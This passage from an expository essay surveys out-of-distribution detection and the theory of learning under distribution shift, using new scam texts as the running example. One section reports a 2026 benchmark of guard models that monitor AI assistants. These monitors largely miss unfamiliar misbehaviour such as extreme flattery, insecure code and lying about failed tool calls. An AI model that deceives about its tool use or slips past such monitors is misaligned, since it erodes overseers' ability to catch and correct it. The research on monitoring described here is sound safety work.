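*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on modern networks and found that it can fail. The researchers trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers averaged 2.39, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely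 than the kind of image it had trained on. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.83 bits) than to clothing (2.96 bits).

A model trained on house numbers, however, didn't assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues explained this difference for a simplified version of Glow using the means and variances of the pixels and the curvature of the model's density. House-number images vary less than the photographs, so they are close to the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Text may have a similar problem, since a scammer's opening "Hi, how are you?" is more probable than almost any particular genuine message.

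Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. They give an example in which a better density model makes a worse detector.

Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from N(2,1). The company models the familiar data as N(μ,1) and treats inputs further from μ as more unfamiliar because their density is lower. The correct model, with μ = 0, gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it treats them as equally unfamiliar. But −2 is about 400 times more probable under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one, while 2 is about seven times more probable under the unfamiliar one.

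To get the AUROC, let X be a familiar input and Y an unfamiliar one. The detector ranks them correctly if |Y| > |X|, which happens exactly when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These are independent normal variables, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The AUROC is therefore 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.855.

If μ is instead −10, the model fits the familiar data very badly. But almost every input lies to the right of −10, so the detector treats larger numbers as more unfamiliar. It ranks a pair correctly whenever Y > X, and its AUROC rises to 0.921. No score can achieve a higher AUROC, because the ratio given by Bayes' rule, e^(2x − 2), also increases with x and so ranks inputs in the same order.

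The absurd model does better only because the unfamiliar inputs lie on the right. If they came from N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model would still score 0.855. A company that doesn't know what the next scam will look like can't pick a bad model that happens to detect it. But the example does show that improving the fit to familiar data needn't improve detection. Li and colleagues saw this with real images. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which corresponds to a density model of a network's features. As they gradually replaced the model's estimated covariances with a crude default, the fit got worse and detection of the unfamiliar images steadily improved.

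### Pretraining and distant inputs

OOD detection often works better than these results suggest. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five collections of unfamiliar images. In many models, the Mahalanobis distance depended on the overall size of an input's features, so images with small feature values were classed as familiar, including blank images of a single colour. Scaling every input's features to the same overall size before computing the distance reduced the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The best model had a miss rate of 17.7%.

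That average combines very different results for far and near inputs. One pretrained model missed 1.3% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs that researchers usually count as far from ImageNet. It missed 46.9% of the images from SSB-hard, a collection chosen to be near ImageNet. New scams are mostly near inputs, because scammers want their messages to resemble genuine ones.

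Pretraining on more data helps a lot. In Müller and Hein's tests, one large network had a miss rate of 36.2% when trained on ImageNet alone, and 18.8% when first trained on a much bigger collection with about 21,000 classes. Li and colleagues also recommend pretraining on many classes. On their near collection, the miss rate of the maximum softmax probability was 83% for a small network and 56% for the very large pretrained one. They add that part of the benefit can be an illusion, because the images in that collection come from the same 21,000 classes and so weren't unfamiliar to some of the pretrained models. Mixtral's good result on recent spam may be partly an illusion for the same reason.

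Higher accuracy on familiar inputs does not always bring better detection of unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detection methods on 56 networks that had the same architecture and training dataset and differed only in training method. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the level the standard training recipe achieves. Beyond that it declined slightly, because some techniques that raise accuracy also compress the networks' features and make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

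No method was best in every case. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and method accounted for another 21%, more than either the network or the method alone. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on smaller image collections and found that the best ones changed in a fairly regular way with the architecture and with how far the unfamiliar images were from the training data. The table combines the main results of the three comparisons. Convolutional networks are the older standard design for images, and vision transformers are a newer one.

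| Conditions | Methods that did well | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, near inputs | Energy score, largest logit | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier |
| Convolutional network, far inputs | Scores based on class centres and boundaries in feature space | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | Scores for the part of the features that the main directions of the training data can't reconstruct | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier |
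| Standard training recipe | Methods that clip or rescale the network's activations | Krumpl and colleagues |
| Heavily regularised training | Nearest neighbours, GRAM, a variant of Mahalanobis distance | Krumpl and colleagues |
| Average over 44 varied ImageNet models | Mahalanobis distance with normalised features | Müller and Hein |

To find its row in this table, a company has to know how far the next unfamiliar inputs will be from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to avoid this requirement by predicting a shortlist of good methods from the geometry of a network's training features alone. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, the gap between the best method on the shortlist and the best available method was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed method. On ImageNet models and vision transformers, however, a random shortlist of the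 same length did about as well.

### Detectors for text

For text, the usual likelihood score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each successive word. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested perplexity on a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It had an AUROC of 0.992 for tweets and 0.483, slightly worse than guessing, for a collection of reports. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.979 for tweets but 0.353 for posts from the forum 4chan, so it usually rated these posts as more familiar than ordinary text. The paper's method, which changes how the detector combines the features of individual words, averaged 0.867 over five collections, compared with 0.776 for perplexity.

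An AUROC below 0.5 means that a score ranks more pairs of inputs in the wrong order than in the right one. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows how this can happen even when the features contain useful information. On a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets, a classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.644, while a distance score using the same features got 0.444. The hateful tweets had a centre further from the reference data but were more tightly clustered. Both properties affect the score, because a group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread. For example, if ordinary tweets are centred on the reference point with a spread of 9, and hateful ones are centred 2 units away with a spread of 1, the average squared distances are 0 + 9 = 9 for ordinary tweets and 4 + 1 = 5 for hateful ones, so the hateful tweets look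 more familiar.

Saghir also tested four scores on text-message spam, with ordinary messages as the familiar data. One score had an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when he compared only spam and ordinary messages of similar length, so the score had been detecting little more than length. The other three still had AUROCs between 0.805 and 0.848 after matching by length. These results are encouraging, but they come from one very small language model, and the matching meant discarding much of the data.

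*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test for AI safety. Many developers use a second model, called a guard model, to flag unsafe conversations with an assistant. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. The researchers therefore trained their own guard model on restricted data and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour they had left out, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about failed software calls. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

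The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar misbehaviour but an average of only 38.8% of the unfamiliar kinds. Adding perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance to its score raised the average to 45.7%, with most of the gain coming from a few kinds. Detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. Detection of insecure code rose from zero to 0.6%, and no method caught 20% of either insecure code or deception about software calls. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, at 37.1%, because its members made nearly the same judgements.

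Larger models did better with every method, but adding out-of-distribution (OOD) detection was a more efficient way to improve results than increasing model size. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and the best OOD detector matched or beat one about 20 times larger without a detector. Feng and colleagues also tried training on more kinds of misbehaviour. This helped with some kinds left out of training, such as concealed use of software tools, but for most it added little beyond what their similarity to particular kinds in the training data could explain.

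### Unfamiliar but harmless

Feng and colleagues also tested harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added, and 10.9% when perplexity was added instead. The conversations were indeed unfamiliar, since the training data contained no Swahili, but a company that used the distance-based detector would have blocked nearly all its Swahili-speaking customers. Once the researchers knew about the problem, they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined what was familiar, and the false alarms fell to 7.6% with no loss of recall. However, somebody first has to confirm that the unfamiliar messages are harmless, because a scammer would benefit if his own texts were added by mistake.

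A detector's score can show that an input is unfamiliar, but it gives little information about how the input differs from the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that several standard detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but gave overlapping scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image, such as flipped photographs and butterflies. The paper proposes a method that adds noise to an input, has a generative model remove the noise step by step, and records several measurements along the way. These measurements give more information about what has changed, but someone still has to decide which changes matter.

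Even with a fairly good detector, the phone company's staff would have to read many texts to find a few scams. Suppose that 300 of its next 10,000 texts are unfamiliar and that 15 of those are new scams. Suppose also that the detector misses 35% of unfamiliar texts, about the average that Müller and Hein achieved on images, and that it misses scams at the same rate. It flags 5% of the 9,700 familiar texts, which is 485, and 65% of the unfamiliar ones, which is 195. Staff would have to read all 680 to find about ten scams. A stricter threshold would flag fewer texts but miss some of those ten.

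## What can be guaranteed when the data may change?

A better detector could remove some of these shortfalls, but others are mathematical limits on any possible method. Theorists have studied whether a company can know how accurate its system is on new data, when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar data, and whether a system can at least refuse to run when its accuracy is in doubt. Their results are exact but rest on assumptions that may not hold for scams.

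### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Suppose a courier sends customers the text "Your parcel is delayed. Reply YES to rearrange delivery." Last year this message made up 1% of the phone company's traffic and every copy was genuine, so the detector passes it. This year it makes up 5%. The courier may be running a bigger campaign, or scammers may be sending exact copies and defrauding the people who reply.

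Suppose also that the other texts are the same mix as before, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of them. In 10,000 texts, it makes 475 mistakes on the 9,500 that don't use the template. If the courier sent all 500 copies of the template, the error rate is 4.75%. If scammers sent the 400 extra copies, the detector makes 400 more mistakes and the error rate is 8.75%. The company has the same 10,000 texts in both cases, so any estimate of the error rate from the texts alone is also the same, and it must be wrong by at least two percentage points in one of them.

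*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Suppose a company knew more than any real one does: the exact distribution of last year's messages and labels, p_s(x, y), and the exact distribution of this year's messages without labels, p_t(x). Proposition 1 shows that, without further assumptions, the company could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data if and only if this knowledge left just one possibility for p_t(y|x), the correct labels of the new messages.

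For one half of the proof, suppose that only one labelling is possible. The company can then calculate how often any classifier disagrees with it. For the other half, suppose that two labellings are possible and that they differ on some messages. Take a classifier that labels a message "legitimate" if it is more likely to be a scam under the first labelling than under the second, and "scam" if it is less likely to be one. Its error rate is higher under the first labelling, but the company has the same information under both, so it cannot tell which error rate is right. The detector that passes the courier's template is a classifier of this kind. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1).

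A company can estimate its current error rate by assuming a particular kind of shift. Under covariate shift, each message keeps its old label, so the company can re-weight last year's labelled messages by p_t(x)/p_s(x). Each old copy of the template then counts five times and every other message counts slightly less than once, which gives an error rate of 4.75%. This estimate is correct for the courier's campaign but not for the scam. The method also requires last year's data to include every kind of message arriving now, because otherwise there is nothing to re-weight. Under label shift, the weights are p_t(y)/p_s(y), the ratio of each class's current frequency to its old one.

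The two assumptions can give different error rates from the same data. The detector in the first section's table flagged 8% of texts, and half of those were scams. Suppose it now flags 12%, and the company records only whether the detector flagged each text. Under covariate shift, half the flagged texts are still legitimate and 1.1% of the passed texts are still scams, so the error rate is 7.0%. Under label shift, the recall is still 80% and the false-positive rate is still 4.2%. Scams must then have risen to 10.3% of traffic to account for the extra flags, and the error rate is 5.8%.

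Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves but, because of a sign error in the proof, wrongly claim that the two answers differ for every classifier. The gap between the answers has opposite signs for a classifier that flags everything and one that flags nothing, so it is zero for some classifier in between. The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the answers differ.

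Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a detector gets 50 of 1,000 held-out texts wrong. The company finds the confidence level that exactly 50 of those texts fall below, say 70%. It then estimates the error rate on new texts as the share that fall below 70%. Some texts below 70% are classified correctly and some above it are classified wrongly. The method relies on these two groups being the same size in the new data, as they were in the held-out data.

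For an ImageNet classifier tested on naturally shifted images, the best version of the method misestimated accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. On four collections in which familiar classes contained subgroups absent from training, its average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, though the earlier methods did worse. Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple model where the only change is how often a misleading cue agrees with the true label. The classifier in that model errs only when the cue disagrees with the label, so the number of errors and the number of low-confidence answers rise and fall together. If the new examples instead lie closer to the boundary between the classes, the method can overestimate accuracy.

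The method fails silently with the courier's template. If the detector is confident that the template is harmless, the estimate is 4.75% no matter who sent the extra copies.

Proposition 1 implies that estimates like these depend on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm. It doesn't imply that they are usually bad, and they seem to stay fairly accurate under many ordinary shifts. The limit no longer applies once the company has new labels. Reading about 1,000 randomly chosen texts would normally be enough to tell an error rate of 4.75% from one of 8.75%.

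### When is unfamiliar data learnable?

The company might settle for a detector that recognises unfamiliar texts, without knowing its overall accuracy. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. If a share α of future inputs is unfamiliar, a rule's overall error is

R_α = (1 − α) × (error on familiar inputs) + α × (error on unfamiliar inputs)

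Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection counts as learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the rules it can choose from. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that this guarantee requires a single rule that does as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is impossible when the two overlap. Suppose 2% of genuine texts and 50% of new scams consist of "Hi, how are you?" A detector could avoid all mistakes on genuine texts by flagging nothing, or on scams by flagging everything, but it can't do both because it can't tell the identical messages apart.

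The algorithm can't find the best compromise either. If new scams make up 1% of 10,000 texts, flagging every text with the greeting stops 50 scams but blocks 198 genuine texts, so the detector makes fewer mistakes by letting those texts through. If new scams make up 10%, flagging stops 500 scams and blocks 180 genuine texts, so flagging is better. The training data contain no new scams in either case, so the algorithm can't learn from the data which rule is better. OOD detection is therefore not learnable if any pair of distributions is possible, unless the algorithm has no choice about which inputs to flag.

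The AUROC doesn't depend on α, but a similar theorem applies to it. In the previous section's example with normal distributions, the best ranking treats larger numbers as more unfamiliar if the unfamiliar inputs lie on the right, and smaller numbers as more unfamiliar if they lie on the left. An algorithm given only familiar numbers can't determine which ranking to use. For an even mixture of the two cases, no ranking can have an AUROC above 0.855, while the best ranking for either case alone reaches 0.921.

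Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, OOD detection is not learnable with rules of finite VC dimension, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Finite VC dimension means there is a limit to how many inputs the rules can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension, and ordinary classification is learnable with such rules.

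They also find conditions under which learning is possible:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the network is large enough.
- There are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and for each one a single rule is close to the best on familiar inputs and on every possible kind of unfamiliar input.
- The densities of the inputs stay within fixed bounds, and some rule of finite capacity makes no mistakes.

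Learnability under the first condition can mean little in practice. A standard text message has up to 160 characters from an alphabet of 128, so there are about 10^337 possible messages. That number is finite, but the theorem concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit, and no company could collect enough texts to benefit from it.

Fang and colleagues also show that a nearest-neighbour method works in the limit when unfamiliar inputs are at least a fixed distance from familiar ones and all inputs lie in a bounded region. This is consistent with the previous section, which reported better results on far inputs. For near inputs, which may overlap with familiar ones, they say that how to develop a theory is still an open question. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

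### Letting the sample size vary

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out that part of this pessimism comes from how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require a rate of learning that holds for every distribution under consideration, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Non-uniform learnability still requires the algorithm to stop and return a good rule, but allows it to need far more examples for some distributions than for others.

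Garov and Chaudhuri first show that even this weaker goal is out of reach if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. In one example, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If familiar numbers are spread over the whole range, a learner can't tell from any finite sample which number is missing, and the unfamiliar inputs may all be that number. These rules have a VC dimension of 1, so the example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension would be enough when some rule makes no mistakes. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in all cases without overlap. If a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar (α = 0.1), that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from flagging nothing.

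The positive results need stronger assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it collects examples until the accepted region covers nearly all the familiar inputs. The number of examples it needs depends on how spread out the familiar inputs are, so no fixed number is enough for every distribution unless that spread has a known limit.

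A similar method works without a gap if the density of unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly. That density is zero where the familiar inputs are and can't rise sharply just outside, so few unfamiliar inputs lie close to a training example. If the density of familiar inputs changes smoothly instead, the algorithm estimates it and accepts inputs in the regions where it is high.

Another assumption is that the familiar region is convex, so that anything on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar. The algorithm then accepts the smallest convex region that contains its examples. This can fail when most of the familiar inputs lie on the edge of the region. For example, a polygon whose corners lie on a circle leaves out every other point on the circle.

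| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the distribution | One sample size for all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Known minimum distance | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, one density smooth | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, familiar region convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
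| No overlap, familiar region convex, no familiar inputs concentrated on its edge | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have such helpful properties, which would explain why OOD detection often works in practice. This is plausible for nature photographs but less so for scams, because the company can't know in advance how far they will be from genuine texts. Convexity is also doubtful for text, since a message halfway between a bank alert and a note from a relative might well be a scam.

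The number of examples required can also be enormous. If the familiar inputs fill a 20-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times τ, covering it takes at least 5^20 examples, or about 95 trillion.

### Refusing to classify a batch

Another approach is to let the system refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new ones. It either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two requirements:

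- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε, a small number chosen in advance.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the completeness requirement, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The definition makes no assumption about how the new inputs are distributed, but its basic form assumes that one rule from a known set correctly labels both the old data and the new.

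The two equally accurate formulas from the section on training, one based on suspicious links and the other on new accounts, show how this can work. They disagree only about texts that have one of these signs without the other. If the company knows that one of the formulas is correct, but not which, it can count this month's texts on which they disagree, without any labels. If these make up 0.5% of traffic, both formulas have an error rate of at most 0.5%, so the company can safely use either. If they make up 5%, it should reject the batch.

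Real sets of rules are usually infinite, so Klivans and colleagues need more efficient tests. One method compares the averages of the inputs, and of products of several inputs, in the old and new data. If these averages match closely, a polynomial that fits the old labels will also fit the new ones. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, and its average depends only on the averages being compared. The method gives a workable test for linear classifiers when the training inputs follow a normal distribution.

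For some other sets of rules, any such test needs an impractical amount of data. Suppose a scam detector uses d yes-or-no warning signs, and the company assumes only that adding a warning sign never turns a scam into a legitimate text. Klivans and colleagues prove that for large d, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples, even if the training inputs are uniformly random. With 1,000 warning signs, that is about a trillion examples.

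### A change in the labels alone

The same paper proves that a learner can't detect a change that affects only the labels. The learner trains on messages labelled by some rule f, then receives new messages with exactly the same distribution. In one case f still labels them correctly, and in the other every correct label has flipped. The learner never sees the new labels, so its input is identical in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept in both, but a classifier that does well in the first case is wrong about nearly everything in the second.

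Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, but smaller versions can easily happen. In the first section, a courier stopped texting customers about customs fees and scammers began sending the same text. If that text makes up 5% of traffic before and after, the distribution of messages hasn't changed, so the learner must accept the batch, and the detector passes all the new scams.

To allow for such changes, theorists weaken the soundness requirement using a quantity called the joint error:

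λ = the smallest value, over all rules in the set, of (error on the old data) + (error on the new data)

If one rule is correct for both, λ is 0. In the customs-fee case, λ is at least 5%, because a rule that passes the text is wrong about it this year and a rule that flags it was wrong last year. An accepted classifier is then guaranteed to have an error rate of at most some multiple of λ, plus ε. For the general method that compares averages, the proven bound is 32λ + ε. With λ at 5%, this bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

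*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) later brought the bound close to the theoretical optimum for many sets of rules. Some of the paper's learners also accept a wide range of harmless shifts, whereas the original definition required acceptance only when the inputs hadn't changed.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a bound with a particularly simple proof. Suppose that for every rule f in the set, a detector h satisfies

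(share of new texts on which h and f disagree) ≤ (f's error on the old data) + s

The company can check this with only its old labels and the new unlabelled texts. Some rule f achieves the joint error λ. Whenever h is wrong about a new text, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too. So h's error on the new data is at most f's error on the old data, plus f's error on the new data, plus s, which adds up to λ + s. The company can make s small by training the detector well and rejecting batches that have changed too much. But as Stavropoulos notes, it generally can't estimate λ without labels for the new data. The guarantee can hold even when a new scam gets through.

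### Neural networks and individual messages

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends these guarantees to some neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. The test builds features from both old and new examples, then checks whether those features vary together in the same way in fresh samples of each. An accepted network has an error of at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any of the networks considered achieves on the training data.

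For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, the running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs and the required accuracy, provided that the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For deeper networks with more general units, the proven running time is exponential in the width of the first hidden layer. This is progress, but a large gap remains between the theory and the networks that companies use. Like the earlier results, it does not protect against a change in the labels alone.

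A phone company also can't reject a whole month's batch of texts because 1% of them look odd. In a related model called PQ learning, the system rejects individual inputs instead. It may reject at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, and it may both accept and misclassify at most a share ε of all new inputs.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that learning with the option to reject whole batches is as hard as learning with the option to reject individual inputs, if nothing is assumed about the training distribution. The more surprising half of the proof turns a learner that rejects batches into a system that rejects individual inputs. When the learner rejects a batch, it has found some difference between old and new inputs. The system runs the learner repeatedly to divide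 the inputs into regions. It rejects inputs from regions where new inputs greatly outnumber old ones, and uses the learner's classifier in regions that the learner accepts. The remaining regions contain too few new inputs to matter.

Earlier researchers had linked the per-input model to a problem in learning theory that no one has solved efficiently despite decades of work. Because the two models are equivalent, the link also applies to batches, so there is probably no efficient learner of either kind, even for simple linear classifiers, without assumptions about the training data. This is less discouraging than needing assumptions about next year's scams, because the company has some control over its training data. But PQ learning also assumes that the same rule labels old and new inputs, so the customs-fee scam would still get through.

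### A ceiling on recall

The last limit applies to any detector that judges items one at a time, even if its designers know exactly what the new scams look like. Let m(x) be the share of scams that look like x to the detector, and l(x) the share of legitimate texts that do. If the detector flags the set A, its recall is the sum of m(x) over A, and its false-positive rate is the sum of l(x) over A. Therefore

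recall − false-positive rate = sum over A of (m(x) − l(x))

This sum is largest when A contains exactly those texts for which m(x) is greater than l(x). Its largest value is the total variation distance between scams and legitimate texts. The distance is 0 if the two look the same to the detector and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

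Here is an invented example in which the detector can see only whether a text contains a link and whether the account is new.

| Type of text | Share of scams | Share of legitimate texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, new account | 20% | 1% | +19 points |
| Link, old account | 20% | 9% | +11 points |
| No link, new account | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| No link, old account | 50% | 80% | −30 points |

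The positive differences add up to 30 points, so the distance is 0.30. A detector that flags every text with a link reaches the limit, with a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If the company can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, recall can't exceed 31%. By flagging whole types of text, it can reach only 20%, so the bound isn't always achievable.

At any threshold, a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most d, the distance between scams and legitimate texts. The first section's detector had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4.2%, so d must have been at least 0.758 for last year's scams. Suppose scammers now imitate genuine texts until d is 0.1. With a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is then at most 11%. If scams make up 5% of traffic, the detector catches at most 55 of the 500 scams in 10,000 texts while flagging 95 legitimate texts.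 The same limit on recall means the AUROC is at most ½ + d − d²/2, or 0.595 when d is 0.1.

A more capable model can't exceed this ceiling with the same information, but more information can raise it. Adding the wording of a text, the account's recent activity or the replies can increase the distance but can't reduce it. A scam must differ from an honest message somewhere, because the scammer wants the victim's money, but that difference may be in a later phone call that the company never sees.

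The bound doesn't show how close real scams are to legitimate texts, and that distance is hard to measure for anything as varied as language. The bound is also optimistic for new scams. To reach it, the company has to know which texts are more common among scams than among legitimate texts, and it can't learn this from examples that contain no new scams.

The company can overcome the limit on single messages by judging many together. Suppose the distance is 0.1 and the company knows which texts to count. Among 1,000 independent texts from one sender, it should expect about 100 more of the suspicious types if the sender is a scammer than if honest. Chance variation in either count has a standard deviation of at most 16, so the company could tell a scammer from an honest sender almost every time. A scammer can respond by sending only a few messages from each of many accounts, and the company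 must then work out which accounts belong together.

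## Why is a new manipulation often noticed only after it has spread?

A company can detect a manipulation by comparing many messages, even when no single message reveals it. But by the time the company has enough messages to compare, its customers have received them too. How many messages get through depends on how rare the manipulation is, how far false alarms outnumber real ones, which mistakes the company learns about, and how the manipulators respond.

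### How many texts it takes

Suppose a gang starts sending a new kind of scam text, which makes up a share ε of all texts. A company wants to know only whether the new scam is present, not which texts belong to it. Assume, in the company's favor, that it already knows exactly what the scam looks like. Let l(x) be the share of ordinary texts that are of type x, and m(x) the share of new scam texts that are of type x.

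A good test gives each text the score

m(x)/l(x) − 1

and adds up the scores. The score is positive for types of text that are more common among the new scams than in ordinary traffic. When ε is small, this is almost the same as the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test possible.

Ordinary texts have an average score of 0. The variance of their scores is

χ² = sum over x of l(x) × (m(x)/l(x) − 1)²

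Statisticians call this the chi-squared divergence. It measures how unlike ordinary texts the scams are, and it also happens to equal the average score of a scam. Among n texts there are about nε scams, which together raise the total score by nεχ². Chance variation in the total has a standard deviation of about √(nχ²). The scams therefore shift the total by

nεχ² / √(nχ²) = ε√(nχ²) standard deviations

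To keep false alarms to 1%, the company raises an alarm only if the total is more than 2.33 standard deviations above zero. For the total to pass that line 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 3.17 altogether. Setting ε√(nχ²) equal to 3.17 and squaring both sides gives

n ≈ 10/(ε²χ²)

For example, suppose every new scam asks for a reply, and so do half of ordinary texts. A text that asks for a reply scores 1 and any other text scores −1, so χ² = 1. If the scam makes up 1% of traffic, the company needs 100,000 texts before it can expect to notice, and 1,000 of those are scams. In 100,000 texts, the company would normally see 50,000 requests for a reply, with a standard deviation of 158, but with the scam it sees about 50,500.

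If the scam makes up only 0.1% of traffic, the company needs 10 million texts to detect it, and 10,000 copies of the scam arrive before it does. A scam that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many texts to detect, so ten times as many copies get through.

Conspicuous manipulation is much easier to find. If every new scam contains a phrase that never occurs in ordinary texts, the company only has to wait for the phrase to appear. At prevalence ε, the chance that n texts include no scam is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 20% after about 160 texts at 1% prevalence and 1,600 at 0.1%. Either way, only one or two scams get through. Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015) prove in *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* that the best test's error probabilities shrink roughly like e^(−nε²χ²/8) when signals are weak. When signals are strong, the probability of missing the scam shrinks like e^(−nε), however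 conspicuous the scam is, because no test can find a scam in a sample that doesn't contain one.

### Not knowing when it starts

The calculation assumed a single test on one batch of texts. But the company doesn't know when a scam will start, so it has to keep testing, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. Factories had this problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when engineers developed the first methods for detecting that a production line had gone wrong. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the methods that followed.

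One of the best detection methods is CuSum, short for "cumulative sum". For each new text, it calculates how many times more probable the text is with the scam present than without it, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, CuSum resets it to zero. In the example with 1% prevalence, each text that asks for a reply adds about 0.01 and each other text subtracts about 0.01. If the company can accept an average of one false alarm per 10 million texts, it can safely set the alarm threshold at ln(10,000,000), or about 16.1.

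For any method with that false-alarm rate, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

ln(10,000,000) / KL

when false alarms are rare. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that a text adds to the total once the scam has started. For a rare scam, this is about ε²χ²/2. The company therefore needs about 320,000 texts, and 3,200 scams arrive before the alarm.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats ordinary traffic as constant. The alarm depends on requests for a reply rising from 50% to 50.5% of texts, and a popular television vote could cause the same rise. Collecting more texts reduces chance variation, but it doesn't help distinguish a scam from a change in what honest people send.

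### Faint signals of unknown strength

The company usually doesn't know how common a new scam is or how much it stands out. Suppose a detector gives each text a strangeness score. For ordinary texts, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and for new scams the mean is μ instead. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) examines when a test can detect that a large sample contains a few such items. One of its examples is a biological attack, where a few places report slightly more of a symptom than usual before any one place has an obvious outbreak.

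They write the share of unusual items and the size of the shift as

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

so a larger β means a rarer scam and a larger r a more conspicuous one. The following boundary, which builds on earlier work by Yuri Ingster, separates the possible from the impossible:

- r = β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
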